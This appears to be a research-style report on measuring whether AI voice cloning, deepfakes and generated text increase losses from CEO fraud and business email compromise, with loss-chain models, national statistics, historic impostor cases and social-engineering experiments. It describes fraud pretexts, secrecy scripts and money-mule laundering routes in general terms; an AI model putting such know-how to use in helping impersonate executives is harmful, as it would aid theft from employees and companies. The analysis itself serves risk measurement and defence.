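# Measuring AI impersonation and persuasion risk against existing executive fraud

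## What is executive fraud, and what would count as AI making it worse?

Executive fraud is a crime in which someone poses as a senior executive to make an employee pay money or release information. Banks and police forces usually call it CEO fraud, although the impostor may claim to be another executive, such as the finance director. The crime predates voice cloning and can be committed with a plausible email address or an ordinary telephone call. AI impersonation, a newer method, uses a cloned voice, synthetic video or generated text to pose as a particular real person. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee joined a video call with synthetic versions of colleagues. But Help Net Security's *Authorities break up gang responsible for €38 million CEO fraud* reports that a Franco-Israeli gang took almost €38 million from a Paris property developer in December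 2021 by posing as lawyers, and it doesn't mention AI. AI increases a loss only if the criminals would have taken less without it, so a large loss involving AI is not enough to show that AI made it larger.

### How the fraud categories overlap

The main American category is business email compromise (BEC), the FBI's term for payment fraud through hacked or imitated business email accounts. The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, a public notice with figures up to the end of 2016, describes five versions. In the first, a supplier's bank details appear to change and the company pays its next invoice to the criminal. In the second, an executive appears to order a transfer. In the third, criminals hack an employee's mailbox and bill that employee's business contacts. In the fourth, they pose as lawyers handling a confidential matter. In the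 fifth, which may not involve a payment, a message in an executive's name asks the personnel department for staff tax records.

The FBI notice uses "CEO fraud" only for the fake transfer order, but the request for tax records fits the definition equally well. *CEO fraud*, a page from the Belgian banking federation Febelfin, also lists confidential information among the things an impostor may want. The "email" in BEC is now misleading, because the definition in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, extends to phone numbers and virtual meeting applications. A fake executive on a video call can therefore count as BEC.

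British statistics instead treat CEO fraud as a type of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick victims into authorising payments themselves. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade body UK Finance, divides APP fraud into eight types of scam, including CEO fraud and payment redirection, which UK Finance calls invoice and mandate fraud. Payment redirection diverts a genuine payment to a criminal's account, whereas a CEO fraudster usually invents the reason for paying. The two overlap when a fake chief executive asks for a change of payment details, a request that UK Finance describes as common.

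Put together, the American and British categories overlap roughly as follows.

| BEC but not APP fraud | Both BEC and APP fraud | APP fraud but not BEC |
|---|---|---|
| CEO fraud that obtains staff records | CEO fraud that obtains a payment | Fake police officers and bank staff |
| A forged order sent straight to the company's bank | Payment redirection | Purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams |

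Some organisations do not separate the terms. Europol's *CEO/Business Email Compromise (BEC) Fraud*, a leaflet from the EU's police agency, gives a single definition for both, which includes paying a fake invoice. Anyone comparing figures has to check which category they cover. For example, the FBI recorded about $3 billion of BEC losses in 2025, while UK Finance recorded £5.6 million of CEO fraud.

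### One fraud, from target to laundering

The gang that robbed the Paris developer had defrauded a metallurgy company in Haute-Marne, in north-eastern France, earlier the same month. That smaller case was an ordinary CEO fraud and followed the stages that police agencies often describe.

The first is choosing and studying a target. Published accounts do not explain why the gang picked this company, and according to the FBI notice, how criminals select victims is largely unknown. The study of the target is better documented. Criminals then find out who can make transfers and what procedure those people follow. Febelfin describes them contacting staff for this information while posing as auditors or a government department.

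The next stage is the approach. In early December 2021, a man posing as the chief executive called the company's accountant and asked for an urgent, confidential transfer of €300,000 to a bank in Hungary. Europol's *Fraud Scams Targeting Employees* describes the usual script for this stage as a sensitive pretext such as a merger or a tax inspection, a demand for secrecy, and pressure to skip the normal authorisation. The accountant paid and, within days, tried to send another €500,000, still believing the order came from the chief executive. This second transfer exposed the fraud. Investigators traced the call to a number in Israel.

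The last stage is laundering, which has to happen before the victim's complaint can stop it. In the gang's larger fraud, the developer's money went through several European countries, then to China and finally to Israel, passing through the accounts of money mules, people who receive stolen funds and send them on. According to Help Net Security, Hungarian accounts alone took in more than €7 million before the holders withdrew it in cash or transferred it abroad. Other gangs use other routes. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) lists banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong as frequent intermediate stops, and reports that more money is going directly to accounts held for payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges.

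### What AI can replace in that sequence

Voice cloning can make an impostor sound like the executive on the telephone. How much this helps depends on whether the employee knows the executive's voice, and often the employee may not. Europol's warning signs of CEO fraud include contact from a senior official with whom the employee does not normally deal. Synthetic video can also supply the executive's face, which lets criminals use video, a channel that human impostors could hardly use.

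Language models do more to replace a fraudster's labour than to imitate a person's likeness. They can summarise public information about a company, draft the message, translate it and answer replies. The FBI report describes chat generators quickly producing official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive.

A gang using these tools still needs bank accounts to receive the money and people to empty them, although AI may help there too. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using deepfakes to get past identity checks when opening accounts. Both companies sell defences against this, and the foreword doesn't count such cases, so it shows that this is possible but not how common it is.

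### The loss chain

A single multiplication connects these stages to the money that victims lose:

**expected loss = attempts × share reaching a target × compliance rate × share of payments that clear × amount × share not recovered**

Suppose a gang sends 1,000 payment requests in a year. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Requests aimed at an employee | 1,000 | 1,000 requests |
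| Share reaching a target | Requests that get past filters to someone able to pay | 50% | 500 employees |
| Compliance rate | Employees reached who do what the impostor asks | 2% | 10 payments ordered |
| Share of payments that clear | Ordered payments that no colleague or bank stops | 80% | 8 payments |
| Amount | Average size of a cleared payment | €50,000 | €400,000 |
| Share not recovered | Part of the money that never comes back | 75% | €300,000 |

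Each percentage applies only to what remained after the row above it. The Haute-Marne case shows why compliance and clearing need separate rows. The company's accountant complied with both requests it received, but only the first payment went through.

A measure of recovery needs to specify whether it counts what victims get back or what criminals lose. OCCRP's *Police Dismantle Franco-Israeli Crime Network Behind Theft of €38 Million* (2023), by a network of investigative journalists, reports that seizures came to roughly 14% of what the gang stole. UK Finance reports that victims of CEO fraud got back 20% of their losses in 2025, but that figure includes both money clawed back from the receiving account and refunds from the victim's own bank, which reduce the victim's loss but not the criminal's takings.

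AI could affect any of the six factors. Cheap generated text could raise the number of attempts, and better text could get more of them past a filter. A cloned voice might make targets more likely to comply, or let the fraudster answer the confirmation call that would otherwise have stopped the payment. A convincing video meeting could make a larger amount seem reasonable, and accounts opened under synthetic identities could make the money harder to trace.

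"AI makes fraud more successful" and "AI makes fraud more common" are therefore different claims, even when the resulting loss is the same. In the example, the expected loss rises to €600,000 if compliance doubles to 4%, or if compliance stays at 2% and the gang sends 2,000 requests. An experiment on employees could test the first claim but not the second, which requires evidence on how many requests criminals send and what each one costs them.

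A rise in one factor can also be offset by a fall in another. A gang that automates its messages might send 10,000 requests, ten times as many as before, but if filters let through 10% and 1% of the people who receive them comply, the expected loss is still €300,000.

### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

Saying that AI made any of these numbers worse requires a baseline, the result without the AI capability being tested. Uplift is the increase over that baseline caused by the capability, but researchers use the word inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND researchers use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, a comparison that leaves out the human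 impostor. The paper also notes that "uplift" presupposes improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be zero or negative. A negative effect is quite possible in fraud, since a poor voice clone could make an employee suspicious of a request they would have accepted in a plain email.

A stricter definition comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Their basic design compares people working alone with ordinary resources such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They then divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it:

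U = (human with AI) ÷ (human alone)

A U of 1 means AI adds nothing. If people score zero alone but not with AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

For executive fraud, the answer depends heavily on which task is measured. If the task is to appear live on video as a particular chief executive, a stranger without AI scores close to zero and U is very large. But people already obtain payments in a chief executive's name without AI, as in the case of the accountant in Haute-Marne, so the baseline for that task is well above zero and U may be modest. Obtaining a payment is the better task to measure because the payment is the harm.

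A ratio can also obscure the amount of harm. Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning studies around the smallest effect that matters for safety, and offer a fivefold ratio as an example. A study designed to detect a fivefold effect could easily miss a doubling of compliance, which in the invented example costs victims another €300,000. A rise in compliance from 2% to 4% is a doubling, while a rise from 40% to 42% is an increase of only one twentieth. Both are rises of two percentage points, so either would produce ten extra payments among 500 employees reached.

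Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what existing means already make possible. Uplift can describe a single factor in the chain, while marginal risk concerns the loss that remains after defences have acted. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) developed a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk from AI models whose weights anyone can download. An analyst specifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk. The last two steps cover how easily defenders could adapt and which assumptions remain uncertain. Defences matter in spear phishing, the use of deceptive messages tailored to a particular target, because an email filter may catch such a message whether a person or a model wrote it. The paper applies its framework to a 2023 analysis of AI spear phishing by Hazell and finds no treatment of existing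 defences and no evidence of marginal risk. It judges the analysis insufficient on its own to show that the risk had grown, but does not call it flawed.

The same reasoning applies to recorded losses. If the gang in the example starts using voice cloning on every call and its takings rise from €300,000 to €600,000, the full €600,000 involves AI, but AI caused only the €300,000 increase.

### Detection is not compliance

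Much of the research on synthetic media measures the detection rate, the share of synthetic recordings or videos that people correctly identify as synthetic. This is not a measure of fraud risk. If listeners recognise only 40% of cloned voices, that does not mean the other 60% would be successful frauds.

The loss chain does not include the detection rate. An employee may believe a cloned voice and still refuse to pay because company rules require a second signature, or may find the voice odd and pay anyway for fear of keeping the chief executive waiting. Participants in a detection test also usually know that some of the recordings are fake, while an accountant taking a call has no such warning. As far as the published accounts show, the Haute-Marne case involved no synthetic voice. Detection may influence compliance, but measuring by how much requires an experiment that records what people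 do when someone asks them for money or information.

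## How much does executive fraud cost, and how often does an attempt succeed?

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 24,768 complaints of business email compromise (BEC) and losses of $3.047 billion, a mean of about $123,000 per complaint. BEC made up 2.5% of the center's complaints but almost 15% of the losses, more than any other type of crime except investment fraud.

The British figures are much smaller. UK Finance recorded 197 cases of CEO fraud, with losses of £5.6 million, and 2,305 cases of payment redirection, with losses of £41.3 million. CEO fraud is the rarest type of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, at fewer than one case in a thousand, but it had the highest average loss, at about £28,000. The average loss from payment redirection was about £18,000.

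French police count CEO fraud and payment redirection together as "false transfer orders". The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, which monitors payment security in France, reports in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) that the national judicial police learned of 640 such cases against companies and public bodies in 2025. Losses totalled €43 million, or about €67,000 per case.

In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) reports A$166.8 million in payment redirection losses but does not give the number of cases. The centre treats payment redirection as another name for BEC, so its figure may include some CEO fraud. Canada's nearest category is spear phishing, which does not have to involve an executive. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Palmares des 10 fraudes les plus courantes en 2025* (2026) ranks it second by losses, with 571 victims and C$67.9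 million lost.

| Country and category | Cases in 2025 | Losses | Mean | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, BEC | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 | A complaint to the FBI |
| UK, CEO fraud | 197 | £5.6 million | £28,000 | An account that lost money |
| UK, payment redirection | 2,305 | £41.3 million | £18,000 | An account that lost money |
| France, false transfer orders | 640 | €43 million | €67,000 | A case known to the judicial police |
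| Australia, payment redirection | Not given | A$166.8 million | Unknown | Not given |
| Canada, spear phishing | 571 | C$67.9 million | C$119,000 | A victim who reported |

### Why the national figures are not comparable

At 2025 exchange rates, the two British categories total roughly $62 million, about a fiftieth of the American figure, although the United States has only about five times as many people. Australia's losses were roughly $110 million, well above Britain's, with less than half the population. Part of these gaps may be real, but the countries count such different things that we can't tell how much from the published totals.

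The largest difference is who can be a victim. The FBI's definition of BEC covers individuals as well as companies, and the bureau's examples include people buying homes. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri received an email that appeared to come from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The case counts as BEC, though it involved neither an executive nor an employer. The FBI's total does not separate private victims from businesses. Its breakdown by age can't be used to separate them either, because an older complainant may be reporting on behalf of a company.

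UK Finance's figures also include home buyers targeted by criminals posing as conveyancing solicitors, but they separate personal accounts from business ones. Personal accounts make up 47% of payment redirection cases and 13% of CEO fraud cases. Excluding them leaves 1,388 cases and £32.8 million across the two categories. These are the closest British figures for fraud targeting company payments, though most of this fraud involves fake supplier details rather than fake executives.

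The average loss also depends on what each source counts. UK Finance counts only accounts that lost money, so it leaves out requests that employees refused. The FBI counts complaints, which people can file without having lost anything, and some people file more than once. In the Canadian figures, the same C$67.9 million averages C$119,000 per victim but C$84,000 per report, because the centre received 813 reports concerning 571 victims. The FBI's average of $123,000 may therefore understate what a successful fraud costs.

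Finally, the figures come from different sources. UK Finance collects data from its member banks, while the French count depends on which cases reach the judicial police. The FBI accepts complaints from abroad, and people in more than 200 countries reported almost $1.6 billion of the losses it recorded in 2025 across all crimes. The Australian total combines reports to a government website, a police reporting platform, the banks and a victim support charity. The National Anti-Scam Centre removes the duplicates it can identify but expects some to remain between the bank and police data.

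### A few large cases dominate

The mean loss from executive fraud is a poor guide to the typical loss because a few cases are very large. The almost €38 million stolen from the Paris developer in 2021 equals 88% of the total French organisations reported losing to false transfer orders in 2025. If a British company had lost $25 million, as Arup did, the UK's CEO fraud total for 2025 would have more than quadrupled.

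The American, British and French totals come without a median, so the size of a typical case is uncertain. Australian data on scams of every kind show how far the mean can exceed the median. About 28,200 people and businesses told Scamwatch, the government's reporting website, that they had lost money. Their median loss was A$400, but the mean was almost A$11,900, about thirty times as much. Most of these victims were private individuals, and online shopping scams were the most common cause, so we can't assume the same ratio for company payments.

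This skew makes annual totals a weak test of whether AI has changed the crime. Suppose one of the 640 French cases had cost €10 million. The other 639 would then average about €52,000 instead of €67,000. If that one case had happened a month later, in January 2026, the national total for 2025 would have been 23% lower, but we could not infer from the drop whether employees had become easier or harder to deceive. The number of cases is less sensitive to a single large theft, but it has the counting problems described above.

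### How much money comes back

British victims of CEO fraud recovered 20% of their losses in 2025, compared with 48% for payment redirection and 80% for scams in which criminals pose as police officers or bank staff. Part of the difference is probably that CEO fraud mostly affects businesses, which tend to recover less than personal customers. UK Finance's figures imply that in payment redirection, personal customers got back about 71% of their money and businesses 38%.

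Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of APP fraud, but the requirement covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities, and only payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts. It doesn't cover a larger company that pays a fake chief executive, so the 20% figure for CEO fraud reflects British refund policy as much as how well banks trace stolen money.

The most widely quoted American recovery figure is more encouraging, but it covers only cases pursued by an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals can move it. In 2025 the team pursued 3,900 incidents involving $1.164 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. This is not a recovery rate for BEC, which used to make up most of the team's work, because in 2025 the team also handled more tech support fraud and more account takeovers, in which criminals seize control of a victim's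 bank account.

The incidents the team handled were not typical complaints. They involved about $298,000 on average, more than twice the mean BEC loss, and the team can act only if it receives full transaction details before the money has gone. The $679 million frozen would equal only 22% of the year's BEC losses even if all of it had come from BEC. Freezing the money is only the first step towards returning it. Victims may recover more through their own banks, but the FBI's figures don't cover that.

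Recovering the money can depend on speed and luck. In August 2025, a group of home buyers sent more than $449,000 to criminals posing as their attorneys. The real attorneys tried to contact the receiving bank and failed, but the full amount was still in the account when the FBI's team made its request. An Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the account that had received the Missouri buyer's money a month earlier. Because the team had already had that account frozen, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it.

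In the loss chain, the share that victims did not recover is 0.8 for CEO fraud and 0.52 for payment redirection, based on the British figures. The share that criminals kept is unknown because UK Finance doesn't separate bank refunds from recovered stolen money.

### How many cases go unreported

All these totals leave out victims who told nobody. The FBI's figures are based entirely on submitted complaints, and the number of people who never complain is unknown, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop (2026).

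Estimates of how many fraud victims do report differ enormously:

- In Australia, the national statistics office estimates that 71% of people who experienced a scam in 2024–25 notified an authority or heard from one, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre.
- In France, a 2023 government survey found that slightly more than one fraud victim in ten files a complaint, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement.
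- In the United States, law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026).

These percentages measure different things. The Australian figure includes people whom an authority contacted first, while the French one counts only those who made a formal complaint. All three cover fraud against the public, not against companies. A company may be more likely to report because it needs its bank's help to recall a large payment, or less likely because it fears embarrassment in front of customers and investors.

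The percentages are too far apart to give a useful estimate of BEC losses. The true American total for 2025 would be about $4.3 billion if victims reported 71% of all losses, and about $152 billion if they reported 2%.

The higher figure also wrongly assumes that unreported frauds are as large as reported ones. The National Anti-Scam Centre warns against this assumption because many people who don't report probably lost little or nothing. The French Observatoire found that victims of online card fraud also tend to report only the larger losses. So the statistics probably miss a larger share of cases than of money. It is safest to treat the BEC total as a minimum for losses that fit the FBI's broad definition. There is no reliable multiplier for estimating the full losses from it.

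British figures are less affected by this problem because they come from the banks. The victim only has to report the fraud to its bank, not the police, and has good reason to if it wants the money back.

### How often an attempt succeeds

Calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attempts, which official statistics barely cover. UK Finance reports that in 2025 banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which criminals move money without the account holder's approval. It publishes no such figure for CEO fraud or payment redirection. Banks can count the payments they block, but they don't learn about fraudulent emails that a company's accountant deletes.

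Agari (2018), which sells email security, measured the success rate more directly by analysing 59,652 messages from 78 email accounts belonging to criminals. It identified ten groups, nine of them apparently operating from Nigeria. In a typical BEC attack, the criminal posed as a chief executive and first sent a short "probe", such as asking whether the employee was at their desk to make a payment. Agari found 0.37 victims for every 100 probes, and 3.97 for every 100 probes that received an answer.

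Outgoing mail is useful evidence because it includes failed attempts and doesn't depend on victims reporting the fraud. The 0.37% rate combines several factors of the loss chain, since a probe produces a victim only if it gets past the filters and the employee complies. Agari didn't specify in its announcement whether a "victim" is someone who agreed to pay or someone whose payment went through, so the rate may include payments that banks stopped.

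Agari's numbers also conflict with each other. Agari reports that 32% of BEC probes received a reply and that 3.97% of answered probes led to a victim. Those rates imply about 1.27 victims per 100 probes, more than three times the published figure of 0.37. To match that figure, the reply rate would have to be only about 9%. The figures for romance scams have the same problem, with a stated reply rate of 72% and an implied one of about 8%. This suggests that Agari counted replies on a different basis from victims, rather than misprinting one number.

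The rates are also ambiguous because an account of the same research on the website of Fortra, another security company, gives them per 100 messages sent instead of per 100 probes. If criminals wrote to the same employee several times, the success rate per employee would be higher than the rate per message.

The sample is also small. Even if a quarter of the 59,652 messages had been BEC probes, a rate of 0.37% would mean only about 55 victims, so a few more or fewer would change the rate noticeably. The criminals whose accounts Agari obtained may differ from those who avoided it, and both filters and payment controls may have changed since 2018. The evidence is weak and comes from a company with a product to sell, but it links real attempts to their outcomes.

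Even a very low success rate can be profitable. The criminals asked for $35,500 on average. If victims paid that amount, a success rate of 0.37% would bring in about $130 per probe, before the cost of laundering the money. A short email costs far less than that to send, and according to the Fortra account, the groups were already starting to automate their probes in 2018.

More recent industry data cover the number of attacks but not their outcomes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that companies with 1,500 to 3,000 employees received about 560 advanced text-based email attacks a month for every 1,000 mailboxes between March 2024 and March 2025. The figures appear to come from Abnormal AI, an email security vendor. Employees reported only 1.46% of the attacks they read, so a company can't simply ask its staff how often criminals approach them.

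Combining this volume with Agari's success rate gives an implausibly high estimate. A company with 2,000 mailboxes would face about 13,400 attacks a year. If 0.37% succeeded, that would be about 50 a year, almost one a week, and the company would lose about $6 million a year at the FBI's mean loss. Either most of these attacks are not requests for payment, or filters now stop far more of them, or the 2018 rate was never typical. Abnormal AI estimates that BEC makes up about 11% of email attacks, but that share refers to a wider set of attacks, so applying it to this volume would not correct the estimate.

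Surveys of company treasurers could not by themselves show how often an attempt succeeds. They can estimate the share of companies that faced an attempt during the year and the share that lost money, but a company that received five fraudulent requests would count the same as one that received 5,000. Even if half of the targeted companies lost money, the success rate per attempt could be far below 1%.

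We therefore can't use these sources to estimate a range for how often executive fraud succeeds today. Agari's two calculations give about 0.4 to 1.3 victims per 100 probes, but they cover only one set of email fraudsters in 2018 or earlier. There is no comparable figure for telephone calls, such as the one to the accountant in Haute-Marne, although a cloned voice would make the most direct difference there.

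## How do human impostors succeed without AI?

Gilbert Chikli, a Franco-Israeli fraudster, swindled French banks and companies by telephone in 2005 and 2006, long before criminals could clone voices. Many people in France credit him with inventing CEO fraud. His trials, and the court cases that followed two large email frauds, show in some detail what an impostor could do with a telephone, a fake email address or a costume.

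### Calls from the chief executive

Chikli's first success began on 25 July 2005, according to CBS News' *Man explains how China helped his $2 billion con game*, an Associated Press investigation drawing on French court documents. A man phoned the manager of a La Banque Postale branch, said he was the bank's chief executive and asked her to help with a secret terrorism investigation. He convinced her by mentioning details of past meetings. A supposed secret agent called "Paul" then phoned her 43 times in three days. On 28 July she took €358,000 in cash to a Paris café and handed it to a woman in the toilets, believing that Paul would check the notes and return them.

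A director of Crédit Lyonnais, another French bank, handed over €1 million in much the same way. The Local reports that she testified that the caller had talked about attacks and confidentiality and had isolated her when she was already under pressure at work. In other cases Chikli asked for bank transfers. An employee of the technology group Thomson sent millions to accounts in Russia, Switzerland and England.

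In 2015 a French court convicted Chikli in his absence and sentenced him to seven years in prison. Accounts of how much he took differ. CBS News reports that he took €6.1 million from five organisations and tried to take more than €70 million from at least 33 others. The Local reports that he took €60.5 million, of which €52.6 million was later recovered. Subtracting the recovered money leaves €7.9 million, so the two accounts don't match even if the CBS figure counts only money that was never recovered.

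The prosecutor said that Chikli had duped 52 employees, most of whom then lost their jobs. That is about ten times the number of organisations that CBS News reported as losing money. Some of the 52 may have worked for the same organisation, but the gap also suggests that many employees complied and someone else stopped the payment. CBS News says many of the attempts failed only at the last moment. Chikli succeeded more often at the compliance step of the loss chain than at getting payments to clear.

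Neither bank manager appears to have called the real chief executive through the bank's own switchboard, which would have exposed the fraud. Each could also withdraw a large amount of cash without a colleague confirming the reason.

### A minister in a silicone mask

Chikli fled to Israel in 2009. From 2015 he and an associate, Anthony Lasarevitsch, led a gang that posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then the French defence minister. This is a rare case in which human impostors used video, though it was not strictly CEO fraud, since the impostor claimed to hold a government office and mostly approached people at the top of organisations. An appeals court sentenced Chikli to ten years and Lasarevitsch to seven, Courthouse News reports.

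The fake minister said France urgently needed money for secret operations, usually to pay a ransom for hostages in Syria, and promised to repay the money. According to Euronews' *Gang on trial for impersonating French minister Jean-Yves Le Drian* (2020), the gang sent letters on ministry letterhead and sometimes appeared on Skype, where a man in a silicone mask of Le Drian sat at a desk between French and EU flags.

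The gang approached more than 150 people, and three are known to have paid:

- The Aga Khan, the leader of the Ismaili Muslims, made five transfers totalling €19.99 million. Three were blocked and €7.7 million disappeared, according to The Irish Times' *Aga Khan among victims of audacious French ‘scam of the century’*.
- Corinne Mentzelopoulos, the owner of the Château Margaux wine estate, sent €5.95 million after three requests.
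- Inan Kirac, a Turkish businessman, sent about €41 million, although some reports give a higher figure.

Together they ordered about €67 million in payments and lost about €55 million. Published totals range from "more than €50 million" to €77.5 million, partly because some seem to include the blocked transfers.

The gang obtained the mask after an early target demanded to see the minister, according to The Irish Times' *How fraudster who wore silicone mask of French minister stole millions*. The mask is the closest precedent for a deepfake video call, but it may not have contributed to any of the known losses. Investigators say that everyone who paid had been contacted only by telephone and never saw the fake minister on video, Modern Ghana reports. The earlier Irish Times account is less clear, since it lists occasional Skype calls among the ways the gang convinced victims.

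The impostor mostly gave himself away by what he didn't know. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon and a friend of Le Drian's, noticed that the caller used the formal *vous* instead of *tu*. Mentzelopoulos mentioned a preparatory course that she and the minister had both taken, and the caller didn't understand her. He also kept referring to Czechoslovakia, which ceased to exist in 1993. She cancelled her transfers, but too late. Another target spotted spelling mistakes on a discoloured letterhead. A cloned voice would not have corrected any of these mistakes, though it might have helped fool a French executive who recognised the fraud because he knew the minister personally.

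The same executive thought the victims were less familiar with the French system and had little corporate structure around them. A large company's payment procedure might have required someone to confirm the request with the ministry, whereas a wealthy individual could order the transfer without that check.

### Two frauds that needed only email

At the end of 2015, an employee of FACC, an Austrian manufacturer of aircraft parts, received an email in the name of its chief executive, Walter Stephan. The email asked for money for a fake acquisition, according to Business Insurance (2016). The company first put the theft at about €50 million. A later court statement, reported by Zawya, and FACC's law firm, Wolf Theiss (2025), both put it at about €54 million. The number of payments is unclear because the law firm refers to one transfer but several foreign accounts.

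Chinese authorities froze about €10.8 million of the money in early 2016. That sum went to a court in Vienna in 2019, and FACC received it after roughly six more years of proceedings. The company got back about a fifth of what it had sent, more than nine years after the fraud.

FACC dismissed Stephan and its finance chief, Minfen Gu, and sued them, alleging that they had failed to set up adequate internal controls. Both denied it. The courts rejected both claims and found that Stephan had not neglected his supervisory duties, so it is hard to say which check was missing.

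The fraud against the cinema chain Pathé Netherlands is better documented. On 8 March 2018 Dertje Meijer, its managing director, and Edwin Slutter, its finance director, received an email from a fake address in the name of an executive at the French parent company. The impostor asked them to finance the purchase of a company in Dubai and promised repayment after the deal. They made four payments totalling €19,244,304 by 27 March, according to DutchNews.nl (2018). The next day the impostor again promised to return the money, and the real head office began asking questions.

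Pathé had a second person reviewing the payments. Meijer consulted Slutter before authorising the first one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Film Boss Sacked After €19m BEC Loss*, and also received an invoice for it. The two directors told each other about their doubts, Security Management reports, but continued to pay and borrowed part of the money from head office, which alerted the Paris office. A second approver adds little protection when both approvers rely on the same false message. The directors could have checked the request by calling the French executive on a number they already had.

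Pathé argued in court that the directors had ignored red flags (von Sychowski, 2018, *Details of Pathé Nederland’s €19.2M Loss to “CEO-fraud” Revealed*). The court nevertheless ruled that the company should not have dismissed Slutter on the spot and ordered it to pay his salary until the end of the year.

| Case | Pretext | Channel | Payments | Loss | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Banque Postale, 2005 | Secret terrorism investigation | Telephone | One, in cash | €358,000 | A call to the real chief executive |
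| Fake Le Drian, 2015–16 | Ransoms and secret operations | Telephone, email, letters, some Skype | Five from the Aga Khan alone | About €55 million | Confirmation from the ministry |
| FACC, 2015 | Confidential acquisition | Email | Unclear | About €54 million, before €10.8 million came back | Disputed in court |
| Pathé, 2018 | Acquisition in Dubai | Email | Four | €19.2 million | A call to head office |

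These cases became famous because the fraud worked and the amounts were huge, so they can't show how often the same approach fails.

### Experiments with human callers and visitors

An experiment records the people who refuse as well as those who comply. Jan-Willem Bullée, a cybercrime researcher, ran three experiments on employees of the University of Twente in the Netherlands, using human impostors or ordinary emails.

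In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 people visited the offices of 118 employees and asked them in person for their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had received information about this kind of deception. A later summary of Bullée's thesis, the University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017), gives 58.6% and 37.0% for a sample of 162. That sample probably includes the original 118, so the two results should not count as separate confirmations.

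In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students call 48 academic staff. The callers said the employee's computer was sending spam and asked the employee to download and run a program, which was harmless. In the control group, 12 of 26 people (46%) did so. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 65%. In the thesis summary, which covers 92 people, the rates were 40% without a warning and 17.2% with one.

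The warning consisted of a leaflet and a card holder with a reminder to verify requests. It seemed to work only briefly. One of the 11 employees who had received it a week earlier complied, compared with six of the 11 who had received it two weeks earlier. Bullée and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for this difference, meaning that a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time if the timing made no difference. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.06.

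The researchers also partly undid the random assignment. After the calls, they asked people whether they remembered the warning and counted those who didn't as controls. Employees who forget a leaflet may also be less careful on the telephone. If so, counting them as controls would make the warning look more effective than it was.

Later evidence suggests that the sudden loss of protection after two weeks is not typical. Koning and Bullee describe a 2020 meta-analysis of 19 studies with 23,146 participants, which found that warnings and training had a medium-sized benefit that declined only slightly over time. About a third of the interventions had no effect or a negative one.

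In the third experiment, 593 employees received an email asking for personal information. The compliance rate was 19.3% for a generic message and 28.9% for one that addressed the recipient by name. Adding a name raised compliance by about half without any AI. An AI-written spear phishing message would need a higher compliance rate than the message with the name to show that the AI had added anything.

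| Request | Channel | People | Complied without a warning | Complied after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over an office key | In person | 162 | 58.6% | 37.0% |
| Download and run a program | Telephone | 92 | 40% | 17.2% |
| Provide personal information | Email | 593 | 19.3%, or 28.9% if addressed by name | Not tested |

The rates fall from the first row to the last, but the request also differed by channel, so the drop doesn't prove that a visitor is more persuasive than an email. People may hand over a key more readily than personal data.

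Employees predicted their own behaviour poorly. The University of Twente (2017) reports that in interviews before the experiments, 97% said they would never give their key to a stranger and all said they would never install the software. Some of those who later complied handed over a whole bunch of keys, including their home and car keys. A survey asking accountants whether they would pay a fake chief executive would probably be no more reliable.

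Executive fraud differs from these experiments in ways that could raise or lower the compliance rate. The telephone callers were students aged 21 to 24 who all followed one script, whereas Chikli adapted to the person on the line and told the Associated Press that a call could last five minutes or four hours. A professional might therefore do better. But compliance might also be lower in executive fraud, because the employees in the experiments could grant the requests in a few minutes with no apparent harm. All of them worked at one university, and the telephone experiment excluded secretaries and support staff, the groups closest to a company's payment clerks.

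### Why a click is not a payment

Companies run far larger tests by sending their own staff simulated phishing emails. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* reports that the security company Cofense sent 135 million of them in 2017 and 2018, and that employees clicked a link, opened an attachment or took another risky step in 12% of cases. According to the same review, many field experiments had weak controls or samples, which may explain some of their contradictory results.

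A 12% click rate is weak evidence of how many employees would make a payment. A simulation can include employees who have no access to the company's bank accounts, and some people click out of curiosity. Clicking also takes only a second, while a fraudulent payment usually takes longer and gives the target several chances to stop. The branch manager at La Banque Postale answered dozens of calls before she handed over any cash, and the Pathé directors had almost three weeks to phone Paris.

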